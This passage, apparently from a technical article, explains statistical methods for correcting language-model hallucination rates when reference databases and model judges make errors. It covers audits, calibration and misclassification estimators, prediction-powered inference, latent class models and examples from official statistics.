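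Naser concludes from the 8 real citations in the lowest group that the published rates are "conservative estimates of true hallucination". A conservative estimate of a problem is normally too low, but every error the audit found at the published threshold was a real citation counted as hallucinated. In the limitations, Naser instead calls the rates "conservative upper bounds", which fits the audit better. That passage mentions only the lowest group, though, and the 71 real citations among the 75 probable matches affect the measured rate about 12 times as much.

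### What the citation audit can't settle

The checker was itself a language model, and its mistakes carry over to the corrected rate. It might have accepted an invented title because the search found a similar real paper, or rejected a real paper that is hard to find online. One more false citation among the 75 probable matches would raise the estimate by 0.3 points, and one more among the 75 confirmed matches would raise it by 0.8 points.

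*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) considers the same problem with human auditors. If their errors are negligible, the usual formulas apply. If experts have settled enough of the same cases to show how often the auditors are wrong, an evaluator can correct for those errors. But if nobody knows how reliable the auditors are, one judgment per item generally isn't enough to determine the true rate, however many items they check. Naser could therefore have learned a lot by having people recheck even a random sample of the 225 citations.

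The corrected rate also covers only whether the cited papers exist, not whether details such as the year are right.

The audit is too small to correct each model's rate separately. Divided evenly among ten models, it includes only seven or eight citations per model in each group. If all eight audited citations from Llama 4 Maverick's probable matches turned out to be real, Wilson's formula would still allow up to 32 percent of that group to be false. Probable matches make up 22 percent of Maverick's citations, so this alone leaves its rate uncertain by 7 points. A standard error of about 0.9 points for every model would require roughly 2,250 checks.

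Naser could instead apply the overall audit results to every model, but this assumes that a probable match is equally likely to be false whichever model wrote it, and likewise for a citation scoring below 65. The assumption looks doubtful for citations below 65. Those that only loosely resemble a real paper, scoring from 30 to 49, made up 37 percent of GPT-5-mini's counted hallucinations and 29 percent of GPT-5-nano's, but only 1 to 3 percent for nearly all the other models. A citation that scores 35 is probably less likely to be real than one that scores 64, so applying the overall results may make the corrected hallucination rates for the two GPT-5 models too low.

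### Reusing an audit at a later date

Statistical agencies would like to audit once and reuse the results, since checking a new sample every month or quarter is expensive. Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*, studied what happens when the true rate changes after the audit, assuming that the program's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In medicine, for example, a disease causes its symptoms, so a test based on symptoms should work equally well on each patient however many people are ill.

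Under this assumption, the calibration estimator no longer gives the right answer on average. Suppose an evaluator audits a model with a true hallucination rate of 20 percent, using a test with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97. About 89 percent of the flagged claims are false, as are 1.3 percent of the unflagged claims. The developer then reduces the model's true rate to 2 percent, and the test flags 4.84 percent of the improved model's claims.

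| Method | Estimated rate |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 4.8% |
| Calibration estimator with the old audit | 5.5% |
| Misclassification estimator with the old audit | 2.0% |

With the old audit, the calibration estimate is worse than no correction. The audit implies that 89 percent of flagged claims are false, but only 39 percent are for the improved model, because false claims have become rare without a similar drop in false alarms.

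Meertens and colleagues show that the calibration estimator's bias is proportional to the change in the true rate and pulls the estimate back towards the old rate. In this example, the true rate fell by 18 points and the estimate is 3.5 points too high. Checking more claims in the original audit doesn't reduce this bias, but it does shrink the misclassification estimator's bias towards zero.

Meertens and colleagues therefore recommend the calibration estimator only when the rate has hardly changed or the program is poor. With a poor program, a small audit and a rare category, the misclassification estimator varies so much that the calibration estimator can be better even after a large change.

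*A new generic method to improve machine learning applications in official statistics* combines the two. It takes the calibration estimate from the time of the audit and adds the change since then, corrected by the misclassification method:

new estimate = old calibration estimate + (new measured rate − old measured rate) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is 20 + (4.84 − 21.4)/0.92, or 2.0 percent. In simulations, the combined estimator varied less than the misclassification estimator, though it too sometimes gave impossible values.

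This correction depends on the sensitivity and specificity staying the same. In a hallucination test, the specificity falls as the database becomes outdated, even if the grader doesn't change, so an audit from last year would correct for too few false alarms.

### Reusing an audit for another model

Moving an audit from one language model to another is riskier, as the earlier example of an independent model and one that copied the database's errors shows. If an evaluator uses the independent model's sensitivity of 1 and specificity of 0.97 to correct the copying model's measured rate of 1.94 percent, the result is

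(0.0194 + 0.97 − 1) / (1 + 0.97 − 1) = −1.1 percent

The copying model's true rate is 4.94 percent. An evaluator who rounds negative estimates up to zero would report that it never hallucinates.

A new audit for each model is safest. An audit should carry over better between two versions of a model with similar training data, and the evaluator can test that assumption by checking perhaps a hundred of the new model's flagged claims and a larger number of its accepted ones. This would reveal a big change in either kind of error.

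### Prediction-powered inference

Much of the recent work on correcting measured rates concerns model judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. Its most common tool is prediction-powered inference, a general method introduced in 2023. It measures the judge's average error in the audit sample and subtracts it from the measured rate:

estimated rate = measured rate − (share flagged in the audit − share false in the audit)

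For the audit at the start of this section, the result is 4.84 − (5.5 − 2.1), or 1.4 percent.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the audit and adjusts it by a weight, λ:

estimated rate = share false in the audit + λ × (measured rate − share flagged in the audit)

With λ = 1, PPI++ is the same as the basic method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. By chance, 5.5 percent of the claims in the audit were flagged, instead of 4.84 percent. The basic method subtracts the whole surplus of 0.66 points. But only 36 percent of the flagged claims in the audit were false, so the surplus should have added only about 0.24 points to the audit's rate of false claims. PPI++ can subtract this smaller amount by setting λ to about 0.36, which gives an estimate of 1.9 percent, the same as the calibration estimator.

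This agreement is expected. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derived the most precise estimator possible for large samples. Like the calibration estimator, it uses the share of correct answers within each verdict group. For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight is equally precise. The basic method is less precise, and the misclassification estimator is the least precise.

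Chen and colleagues also used the methods to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with 414 to 494 human votes per comparison. They used a random tenth of the votes as the audit and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The widths below are for 90 percent intervals.

| Method | Average width of interval (points) |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27–30 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 35–44 |
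| Misclassification estimator | 76–96 |

An interval 76 points wide gives almost no information about a win rate. Even the PPI++ intervals are no better than the audit alone, since 41 to 49 human votes give an interval of about 23 to 26 points by the ordinary formula. The judges were too unreliable to add useful information. Using their raw verdicts would have been worse, because in several comparisons the resulting intervals never contained the true win rate.

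### A dispute over which correction to use

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, nevertheless recommend the misclassification estimator. They consider an audit set that people labelled in advance, whose share of correct answers may differ from the new test's. If it does, the calibration estimator is biased, as in the example of the improved model, and so is prediction-powered inference. The misclassification estimator remains unbiased if the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate on both sets.

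Lee and colleagues also provide a confidence interval that counts the uncertainty from the audit as well as from the test. In the terms used here, with n claims in the test, the variance is approximately

[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − h)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/T + h² × Se(1 − Se)/F] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where m is the measured rate, h is the estimated rate, and T and F are the numbers of true and false claims in the audit. When hallucinations are rare, h² is tiny, so the uncertainty about specificity matters far more than the uncertainty about sensitivity. An evaluator who can choose what goes into the audit set should therefore include mostly true claims.

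The same paper shows when this method is better than spending the same effort on hand-checking the model's answers. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85 percent even in the most favourable case, when half of the answers are wrong. At a hallucination rate of 2 percent, the same formula requires both to be about 98 percent. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on human preference votes was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier set of questions.

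The choice between the methods thus depends on whether a judge treats different models alike. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* with two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam-style questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
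| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Misclassification estimator, shared audit | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Misclassification estimator, separate audits | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate audits | −0.9 | +14.9 |

Gemma was the better model in biology, but the judge's raw verdicts put it well behind. Correcting both models with a shared audit more than doubled the error and gave a 95 percent interval of −49 to −19 points, so the wrong conclusion would have looked statistically significant. Separate audits removed most of this bias from the misclassification estimate, but its interval was more than 100 points wide. PPI++ estimated the direction of the difference correctly but overstated its size.

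Fiedler recommends calculating sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model before trusting any correction. In biology it was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge was close to guessing on Gemma's. A large gap between the two values is a clear warning against sharing an audit between the models, but a shared audit can mislead even when the gap is small. In maths, the values were 0.52 and 0.40, a difference that could have been due to chance, and the shared audit still made a near-tie look like a clear win for Qwen.

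The raw scores of a judge that usually agrees with people can still mislead, though evaluators often cite such agreement to justify using them. In simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was highest, for many measures of agreement, when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a very consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias looks like a significant result.

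*Verify with Caution* (2025) likewise advises researchers not to base their findings only on the error rates that automatic factuality checkers report, and to measure each checker's bias separately for each system it grades.

Arawjo's software, evalstats, applies prediction-powered inference automatically and gives no results if there are fewer than 15 human labels. Fifteen labels are far too few to measure a hallucination rate of 2 percent, because most samples of that size will contain no false claims.

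## Estimating error when no source is known to be right

The corrections so far require checking a sample of claims against better evidence than the database. Sometimes that evidence doesn't exist or costs too much to obtain. If several sources cover the same facts, a latent class model can estimate how often each source is wrong without assuming that any of them is right. It treats the true value of each fact as a hidden ("latent") variable and estimates the error rates from how often the sources agree. The idea goes back at least to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene on the errors of human raters.

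### Three sources and seven unknowns

Suppose a language model and two databases, A and B, each classify the same 10,000 people as living or dead. The true share of living people is p. Each source has two error rates, the share of living people it lists as dead and the share of dead people it lists as living.

The latent class model assumes that the sources err independently once the truth is given. Among living people, for example, those whom A gets wrong are no more likely than the rest to be wrong in B. The probability of any combination of three answers is then

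p × (product of each source's probability of giving its answer if the person is alive) + (1 − p) × (the same product if the person is dead)

Three yes-or-no sources can give eight combinations of answers. Because the shares of the eight combinations add up to 1, only seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns: p and two error rates for each source. With only two sources, there are more unknowns than independent shares, and many sets of error rates fit the data equally well.

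| Sources | Combinations | Separate numbers | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 9 |

Even with three sources, two solutions remain, one in which the sources are mostly right and a mirror image in which they are mostly wrong. The evaluator has to choose the first.

The calculation is easy to follow if each source errs equally often on the living and the dead. Two sources disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If their error rates are a and b, they disagree on a share d = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) of people, which can be rewritten as 1 − 2d = (1 − 2a)(1 − 2b). Combining this equation for all three pairs gives the language model's error rate, h:

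(1 − 2h)² = (1 − 2d₁)(1 − 2d₂) / (1 − 2d₃)

Here d₁ is the language model's disagreement with A, d₂ its disagreement with B, and d₃ the disagreement between A and B. If these are 4.88, 6.8 and 7.7 percent, the hallucination rate h is 2 percent. The same method gives error rates of 3 percent for A and 5 percent for B. Grading the language model against A alone would give a hallucination rate of 4.88 percent.

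A similar method works for facts with more than two possible values, as most have. Two sources that err independently will rarely give the same wrong birth year, so the share of people on whom they agree is close to the product of their accuracies. With three sources, the shares for the three pairs again determine the three error rates.

### Filling in the true value several times

The estimated error rates also show how likely each claim is to be true. Suppose half of the people are alive, and both databases list a person as living but the language model lists the person as dead. If the person is alive, only the language model is wrong, which has a probability of 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.02, or 0.0184. If the person is dead, both databases are wrong and the language model is right, which has a probability of 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.98, or 0.0015. The probability that the databases are right is therefore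 93 percent.

Always choosing the more likely value would count every such claim as a hallucination, although 7 percent of them are true. *Estimating Classification Errors Under Edit Restrictions in Composite Survey-Register Data* (Boeschoten, Oberski and de Waal, 2017) introduced multiple imputation of latent classes (MILC), which avoids this by drawing the true values at random. MILC has five steps.

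1. Draw several bootstrap samples from the linked data. Each is as large as the original, but its records are random picks with replacement, so some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Fit a latent class model to each sample. The estimated error rates differ a little between samples, which shows how uncertain they are.
3. Make one copy of the original data for each fitted model, and fill in a true value for every record by a random draw, using that model's probabilities.
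4. Calculate the figure of interest, such as the hallucination rate, in each copy.
5. Average the results. The variance of the average is the usual sampling variance, plus the variance between the copies, plus that second variance divided by the number of copies.

In simulations by Boeschoten and colleagues, five copies worked about as well as 40. The accuracy of the sources mattered more. When each source was right only 70 percent of the time, the estimates in small tables were biased.

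### Home ownership in the Netherlands

Boeschoten and colleagues applied MILC to 3,011 people in the Netherlands, using two surveys and a register from 2013. The register of addresses and one survey both recorded whether people owned their homes. The two differed for 203 of the 2,997 people with an answer in both, or 6.8 percent. In the other survey, tenants reported whether they received rent benefit, which homeowners can't get.

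Only two sources measured ownership, which was not enough to identify their error rates, so the model also used whether each person was married. Splitting people into two groups this way doubles the independent numbers in the data from three to six and adds only one unknown, a second ownership rate, for a total of six unknowns. This works if the groups have different ownership rates but each source is equally accurate for both. The model also ruled out ownership for anyone on rent benefit.

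| Source | Renters listed as owners | Owners listed as renters | Estimated share of owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 6.6% | 0.1% | 68.3% |
| Register | 5.0% | 4.8% | 64.5% |
| MILC | | | 66.0% |

The survey was almost always right about owners but often listed renters as owners, while the register erred about equally in both directions. If the model is right, treating either source as the truth would therefore have given the wrong ownership rate. Some of the apparent errors may be real changes, because people could have moved between the dates of the sources.

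The study had no error-free record of ownership to test these estimates against. Its published interval for the ownership rate, 65.95 to 65.98 percent, is also far too narrow, because sampling error alone gives a margin of about 1.7 points with 3,011 people.

### Trials with ethnicity and income

In January 2023 the ONS published its first trial of MILC, on ethnicity in one English local authority. The trial used records from hospitals, schools and a psychological therapy service, and divided people into White and Non-White. The method estimated that 87.9 percent of people were White, with an interval of 87.7 to 88.2 percent. Of the people it classed as White, the hospital records listed 12 percent as something else, the school records 13 percent and the therapy records 21 percent. For people it classed as Non-White, the error rates were between 0 and 3 percent.

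These results look doubtful. If the three sources covered the same mix of people, the error rates would mean the sources list 23 to 31 percent of people as Non-White, about twice the final estimate of 12.1 percent. Differences in coverage might explain part of the gap. The ONS didn't test whether the sources' errors were independent, and three of the five fitted models fell short of the recommended level for separating the two categories reliably. The ONS presented the work as a feasibility study and recommended more research.

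The trial also showed two limits that would apply to a hallucination test. MILC can't distinguish a wrong value from a record linked to the wrong person, and it doesn't correct for people missing from all the sources.

For incomes, Oberski, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Quality of Survey and Administrative Data with Generalized Multitrait-Multimethod Models*, used a related method. A multitrait-multimethod model covers several quantities ("traits"), each measured by several sources ("methods"). In its simplest form,

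reported value = constant + slope × true value + source effect + random error

The source effect allows errors from the same source to be related. For example, someone who exaggerates one kind of income in a survey may exaggerate the others too. Oberski and colleagues linked a German telephone survey to the Federal Employment Agency's records for 2,284 people and compared income from full-time, part-time and "marginal" jobs, which paid up to 400 euros a month. They needed only two sources because each reported three related incomes.

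The agency's records were more reliable than the survey for full-time and marginal jobs, but less reliable for part-time work. Only the survey had a source effect, and it was strong. In the best-fitting model, the reported values for about 5 percent of people were unrelated to their true income.

Research on British earnings also shows that official records are not always the better source. *Reconciling Reports* found the survey more reliable than the administrative data, and a combination of the two more reliable than either.

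An evaluator could try the same design with a language model and a single database, using three related fields such as a person's years of birth, graduation and first job. Oberski and colleagues recommend at least 500 linked cases. In their tests, related source effects in the survey and the records did little harm, but those effects were weak. Copied records are a harder problem because they repeat the original's errors exactly.

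### When the sources share errors

Suppose database A lists a dead person as living, B has copied the entry, and the language model correctly says that the person is dead. With the error rates above, the latent class model gives a 93 percent probability that the language model is wrong, because it treats B's entry as independent evidence. Without B's entry, that probability would be 40 percent.

Copying also distorts the estimated error rates. The table applies the formula for three sources to four situations. Each cell gives the true error rate and then the estimate, in percent.

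| Shared errors | Language model | Database A | Database B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 / 2.0 | 3.0 / 3.0 | 5.0 / 5.0 |
| B copies half of its entries from A | 2.0 / 3.5 | 3.0 / 1.4 | 4.0 / 2.5 |
| B copies all of its entries from A | 2.0 / 4.9 | 3.0 / 0.0 | 3.0 / 0.0 |
| The language model repeats all of A's errors | 4.9 / 2.0 | 3.0 / −0.1 | 5.0 / 7.8 |

If B copies everything, the databases never disagree, so the method finds no errors in them and attributes every difference to the language model. The estimate then equals the uncorrected rate. In the last row, the language model has learned A's errors and also gets 2 percent of the other facts wrong. The method misses the copied errors and overestimates the error rate of B, the only independent source.

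This is hard to detect from the data with three yes-or-no sources, because seven unknowns can usually fit seven numbers exactly, whether or not the sources are independent. The slightly negative error rate in the last row is a clue, but an evaluator could easily attribute it to chance.

Independent errors are more plausible when sources collect their information in different ways. Boeschoten and colleagues consider them likely for a survey and a register, but less so for two surveys, because a person may make the same mistake in both. Wikidata, Wikipedia and a language model trained on them are a poor combination by this standard.

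### Judges that make the same mistakes

Few researchers have used latent class models to grade language models, and the published examples combine the verdicts of model judges. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), for instance, uses Dawid and Skene's model to estimate how uncertain a panel's verdict is on each item. None of the published examples seems to include a reference database as one of the fallible sources.

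Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested the independence assumption directly in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. They asked seven models whether answers to reasoning questions matched the reference answers. Each model judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts. People had already labelled the answers, so the true error rates were known.

On the part of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten verdicts from one judge carried only as much information as one or two independent verdicts. A latent class model that assumed independence underestimated the judges' total error in all 42 settings. Its 95 percent intervals for the share of wrong answers that a judge accepted never contained the true value.

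Using different models as judges may not help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on questions about how sentences relate, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models from the same developer and among accurate models, so the problem may grow as models improve.

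However much sources agree, their agreement can't establish an error rate without some assumption about how they err. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without such an assumption, a panel's verdicts are compatible with any true rate from 0 to 100 percent. The judges could all be responding to something unrelated to the truth, such as how confident a statement sounds.

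### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to leave out sources that copy from others. *Consistente schattingen voor categoriale data gebaseerd op een mix van administratieve databronnen* (Boeschoten, in the Dutch statistics magazine STAtOR, 2020) gives the example of an administrative source that takes people's marital status from the population register, and so can't count as a separate measurement. Leaving it out may reduce three sources to two, which are too few to estimate error without further information. An evaluator could remove only the copied entries, but would need to know where each entry came from. The evaluator can't leave out the language model, because it is being tested, and must instead avoid databases that it may have learned from.

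Another remedy is to include the dependence in the latent class model. This requires more data, because the dependence must also be estimated. When Zhang and Martinez added one parameter for the correlation between a judge's repeated verdicts, the method needed five verdicts per item instead of three. Its 95 percent intervals then contained the true value about 90 percent of the time on the balanced part of the test.

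A language model and three databases give the evaluator 15 separate numbers, six more than the nine basic unknowns. The evaluator could use the extra six to test for shared errors or estimate them, but would have to decide which sources might share errors. If all three databases copied the same wrong values, they would still seem right.

The third remedy is to audit a small sample, which can test directly whether the databases' errors are independent. If A is wrong about 3 percent of people and B about 5 percent, and their errors are independent, both should be wrong about only 1.5 people in 1,000. An audit that found 15 in 1,000 would show that the databases share errors.

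Audit results can also help identify the model. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language models to classify code comments, and used 400 human labels as a starting point for estimating the models' error rates. *Quality measures for multisource statistics* (de Waal, van Delden and Scholtus, 2019) cites simulations in which about 50 checked records were enough for a related method that handles numerical data. Fifty claims would be far too few to measure a low hallucination rate.

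An evaluator who has a large enough random audit may not need a latent class model. Zhang and Martinez point out that methods such as prediction-powered inference require fewer assumptions when the aim is only to estimate an overall rate. A latent class model is more useful for estimating how likely each individual claim is to be false, which could help the evaluator choose which claims to check.

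If an audit can establish only minimum values for sensitivity and specificity, it still narrows the range of possible rates. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that

(measured rate + minimum specificity − 1) / minimum specificity ≤ true rate ≤ measured rate / minimum sensitivity

If the measured rate is 4.84 percent, sensitivity is at least 0.90 and specificity is at least 0.96, the true rate is between 0.9 and 5.4 percent. This range is wide, but it holds however many errors the language model and the database share, as long as both minimums apply to that model.

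## Comparing models and reporting uncertainty

People mostly use hallucination rates to compare models, and reference errors distort a comparison differently from a single rate. If a test has the same sensitivity and specificity for two models, then

measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97, true hallucination rates of 2 and 4 percent become measured rates of 4.84 and 6.68 percent. The gap is multiplied by 0.92, shrinking from 2 points to 1.84. The ratio falls much further, from 2 to 1.38, because false alarms add nearly 3 points to both rates.

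| True rates | Measured rates | Measured gap (points) | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 3.92% and 4.84% | 0.92 | 1.23 |
| 2% and 4% | 4.84% and 6.68% | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 10% and 20% | 12.2% and 21.4% | 9.2 | 1.75 |
| 20% and 40% | 21.4% and 39.8% | 18.4 | 1.86 |

The ratio is least reliable for the best models. Halving a model's true rate from 2 to 1 percent would lower the measured rate by only 19 percent.

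False alarms also add noise, so telling two models apart requires more claims. With perfect grading, about 1,140 claims per model would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between hallucination rates of 2 and 4 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. With this test, the same chance requires about 2,510 claims per model.

The formula for the difference follows from one that Scholtus and van Delden (2020) give in *On the accuracy of estimators based on a binary classifier* for changes in a statistic over time. They conclude that the difference between two periods is usually less biased than the figure for either period, though its standard error is about 1.4 times as large. This assumes that the program classifying the cases works equally well in both periods.

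Updating a classifier between two measurements can change the measured rate even when the true rate stays the same. Researchers used a text-mining program to find cyber-related crimes in about 980,000 Dutch police reports from 2016. In a hand-labelled sample of 1,718 reports, 168 were cyber-related and the program flagged 166, because its 35 misses and 33 false alarms nearly cancelled out. The researchers then retrained it to work more evenly across types of crime. The new version flagged 190 reports, catching six more of the cyber-related ones but raising 18 more false alarms. If an agency had used the old version one year and the new one the next, cybercrime's share of reports would have seemed to rise by 1.4 percentage points with no change in crime. For the same reason, a benchmark's maintainers should regrade older models' answers whenever they change the grader or the database.

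### When the order reverses

A test can also have a different specificity for each model. In the example with true rates of 2 and 4 percent, raising the specificity for the worse model from 0.97 to 0.99 lowers its measured rate to 4.76 percent. It then looks slightly better than the other model, whose measured rate is 4.84 percent.

Specificity can differ between models for several reasons. A model that has learned the database's errors triggers fewer false alarms, like the copying model in the earlier example. A model with newer training data may give current values that an old copy of the database contradicts. Style can also matter, because answers with full names and titles are easier to match to the right records.

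Many benchmarks ask every model the same questions, which removes some of the noise from the comparison. Suppose the models with true rates of 2 and 4 percent answer 2,000 questions each. If each model gets different questions, the measured gap of 1.84 points has a 95 percent margin of error of 1.44 points. If they get the same questions, and the test flags both models' answers on 2.5 percent of those questions, the margin falls to 1.12 points.

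Asking two models the same questions doesn't remove the bias from database errors, because the models can answer differently when a record is wrong. If both give the true value, the test wrongly counts both answers as hallucinations, and the two mistakes cancel out in the comparison. If one gives the true value and the other repeats the database's error, the test counts only the correct answer as a hallucination.

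Suppose two models answer the same 10,000 questions, and the database is wrong about 300 of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the true value where the database is wrong | 240 | 120 |
| Repeats the database's error | 60 | 180 |
| Errs where the database is right | 194 | 291 |
| True hallucination rate | 2.54% | 4.71% |
| Measured hallucination rate | 4.34% | 4.11% |

Model B makes nearly twice as many errors but has the lower measured rate. Its lead of 0.23 points is within the margin of error for 10,000 questions, so a careful reader might call it a tie. With 100,000 questions and the same percentages, the difference would be statistically significant, and the ranking would still be wrong.

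### How Statistics Netherlands measures the effect of wrong codes

Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch statistics agency, has a similar problem with its figures for turnover by industry. These depend on a business register that assigns every business an industry code, and some codes are wrong. For example, a business may have changed its activities without telling the Chamber of Commerce.

In *Accuracy of Mixed-Source Statistics as Affected by Classification Errors*, van Delden, Scholtus and Burger (2016) estimated how much classification errors affect turnover statistics for industries in the car trade. They used a form of bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by repeatedly generating new versions of the data.

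1. Estimate the probability that a business in each industry has each possible code. They used an audit sample, past changes in the register and expert knowledge.
2. Give every business a new code at random, using those probabilities and treating its recorded code as the true one.
3. Add up each industry's turnover again.
4. Repeat many times. The average change from the original total is the estimated bias, and the spread of the new totals gives the variance.

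The same researchers applied the method to growth rates in nine car-trade industries in *Evaluating the accuracy of growth rates in the presence of classification errors* (Scholtus, van Delden and Burger, 2019), using the error probabilities from the earlier study. The average probability that a business had the right code, weighted by turnover, was 92.5 to 98.4 percent in seven industries, 83.6 percent in another, and only 71.5 percent for shops selling car parts. Among small car-parts shops made up of at least three legal entities, only 16 percent had the right code, and 27 percent had the code for car-parts wholesalers.

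Redrawing the codes 10,000 times took several days on seven processor cores. Five thousand draws were not quite enough for the smallest industry. A hallucination test would take far less computing, since each claim has only a few possible verdicts.

The 2016 study found that some industries failed to meet preset accuracy standards. It also found that correcting more codes by hand could make an industry's total less accurate. An industry's total includes turnover from businesses wrongly listed in it and omits turnover from its own businesses listed elsewhere. If these two errors roughly cancel out, correcting only one of them makes the total worse. Dividing the checks among industries in fixed shares worked better than giving more to those with less accurate totals, because some of an industry's errors are in records listed under other industries.

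Burger, van Delden and Scholtus (2015) found a similar result in an earlier study of business statistics, *Sensitivity of Mixed-Source Statistics to Classification Errors*. Moving effort from small and medium-sized businesses to large ones made the figures more precise but also more biased, with almost no net gain in accuracy.

Errors can affect growth rates less than totals. The recorded code changes for only about 3 to 4 percent of businesses each year, so most wrong codes persist. A business with the same wrong code in two quarters distorts an industry's growth rate only if it grows at a different rate from the rest of the industry. For example, if errors inflate turnover by 5 percent in both quarters, the growth rate is still correct.

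False alarms distort the ratio between two models' hallucination rates, because they raise a low rate by a much larger percentage than a high one.

Scholtus and colleagues also tried assuming, as a shortcut, that businesses with wrong codes were spread evenly over the other industries. The standard errors for growth rates mostly stayed accurate, but the bias estimates became erratic for the smallest industries. An evaluator with only a rough idea of the error probabilities may therefore be able to estimate the noise in a comparison but not the bias.

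### Estimating the bias without known error probabilities

This bootstrap requires the error probabilities, and it underestimates the bias because it adds new errors to data that already contain some. In the example with a true rate of 2 percent and a measured rate of 4.84 percent, redrawing the verdicts gives an average of 7.45 percent, so the estimated bias is 2.61 points, while the actual bias is 2.84. The difference is small with an accurate grader, but if sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the estimate would be only a fifth of the actual bias.

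Li, Scholtus and van Delden (2024) tried to solve both problems in *A method for estimating the effect of classification errors on statistics for two domains*. Their method needs a number for each case, such as turnover, that tends to differ between the two categories. Restaurants in their data typically had about 20 times the turnover of beauty salons, so a "beauty salon" with a very high turnover is probably a restaurant. The method uses such patterns to estimate how often the codes are wrong. It then draws a likely true code for each business, adds errors to these codes, and measures how the results change.

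To test the new method, they took businesses whose codes were probably right and introduced errors at known rates, leaving 60, 75 or 90 percent of each category correct. In most settings, the new method estimated the bias more accurately than the older bootstrap. It started from an audit of 5 percent of the businesses, but preliminary tests suggested that it would usually work about as well without one. It performed worst when the two categories had the same average.

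A hallucination test could use the model's confidence in each claim to estimate how many false claims the test misses, since models should be more confident on average about true claims. However, this method assumes that the false claims the test misses have the same range of confidence as those it catches. Errors shared by the model and the reference database probably break this assumption. A model that has read the same wrong birth date many times will be confident about it, and the test will mark it as supported. The method will then treat the date as true, so an audit against better evidence is still necessary.

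### An interval for each model and each difference

An evaluator can combine the bootstrap with the correction from an audit. Scholtus and colleagues treated their error probabilities as exact, although these came partly from a small audit. An evaluator can include the uncertainty from the audit by resampling it together with the test.

1. Draw as many questions as the test contains, at random and with replacement. Each question keeps every model's verdict and any audit results.
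2. For each model, recalculate the share of claims flagged, and the shares of audited claims that are false among those flagged and those accepted.
3. Correct each model's rate with the calibration estimator.
4. Subtract the corrected rates to get the difference between each pair of models.
5. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results gives an interval for each rate and each difference.

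If the test asks several questions about each person, the evaluator should sample people instead of individual questions, because errors about one person tend to occur together.

Suppose people check 200 flagged and 1,000 accepted claims from each of the two models that answered 10,000 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the test | 434 | 411 |
| False, of 200 flagged claims checked | 89 | 142 |
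| False, of 1,000 accepted claims checked | 6 | 19 |
| Raw rate | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Corrected rate | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| 95% interval | 1.9–3.1% | 3.8–5.6% |

The corrected difference is 2.2 points in favour of Model A, with an interval of about 1.2 to 3.3 points. These intervals come from the standard variance formula for a stratified sample, and resampling should give similar ones. The corrected rates rank the models in the opposite order from the raw rates, even though the audit checked only about an eighth of each model's claims.

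Accepted claims account for about 80 percent of the variance in Model B's corrected rate, so further checks should go mainly to those claims.

The evaluator can check the 2,400 claims faster by auditing the same questions for both models. Once someone has found a person's birth date in a civil register, comparing it with each model's answer takes only seconds.

If the audit finds no false claims among a model's accepted claims, the resampled interval will be too narrow, as in the citation audit. Scholtus and van Delden point to a Bayesian method for small audits, which can allow for errors the sample missed.

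A leaderboard with many models also needs a precaution against chance differences. Twenty-six models form 325 pairs, so if all 26 were equally accurate and the evaluator tested every pair at the 5 percent level, about 16 pairs would seem to differ by chance. The evaluator could use a stricter level or report the range of ranks that each model takes across the draws.

### Errors the audit could not measure

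The interval covers only random variation in the questions and the audit. It leaves out mistakes by the people who checked the claims, including false values they accepted because every source they consulted repeated them. A sensitivity analysis shows how large such errors would have to be to change the conclusion.

Suppose some of the accepted claims in the example are false but the checkers couldn't tell. If the share is the same for both models, both corrected rates rise by nearly the same amount, and the difference hardly changes. Even if Model B had no such errors, Model A's lead would disappear only if another 2.3 percent or so of its accepted claims were false, nearly four times the share the audit found among them. Model B probably has more of these hidden errors than Model A, because it repeats more of the database's errors.

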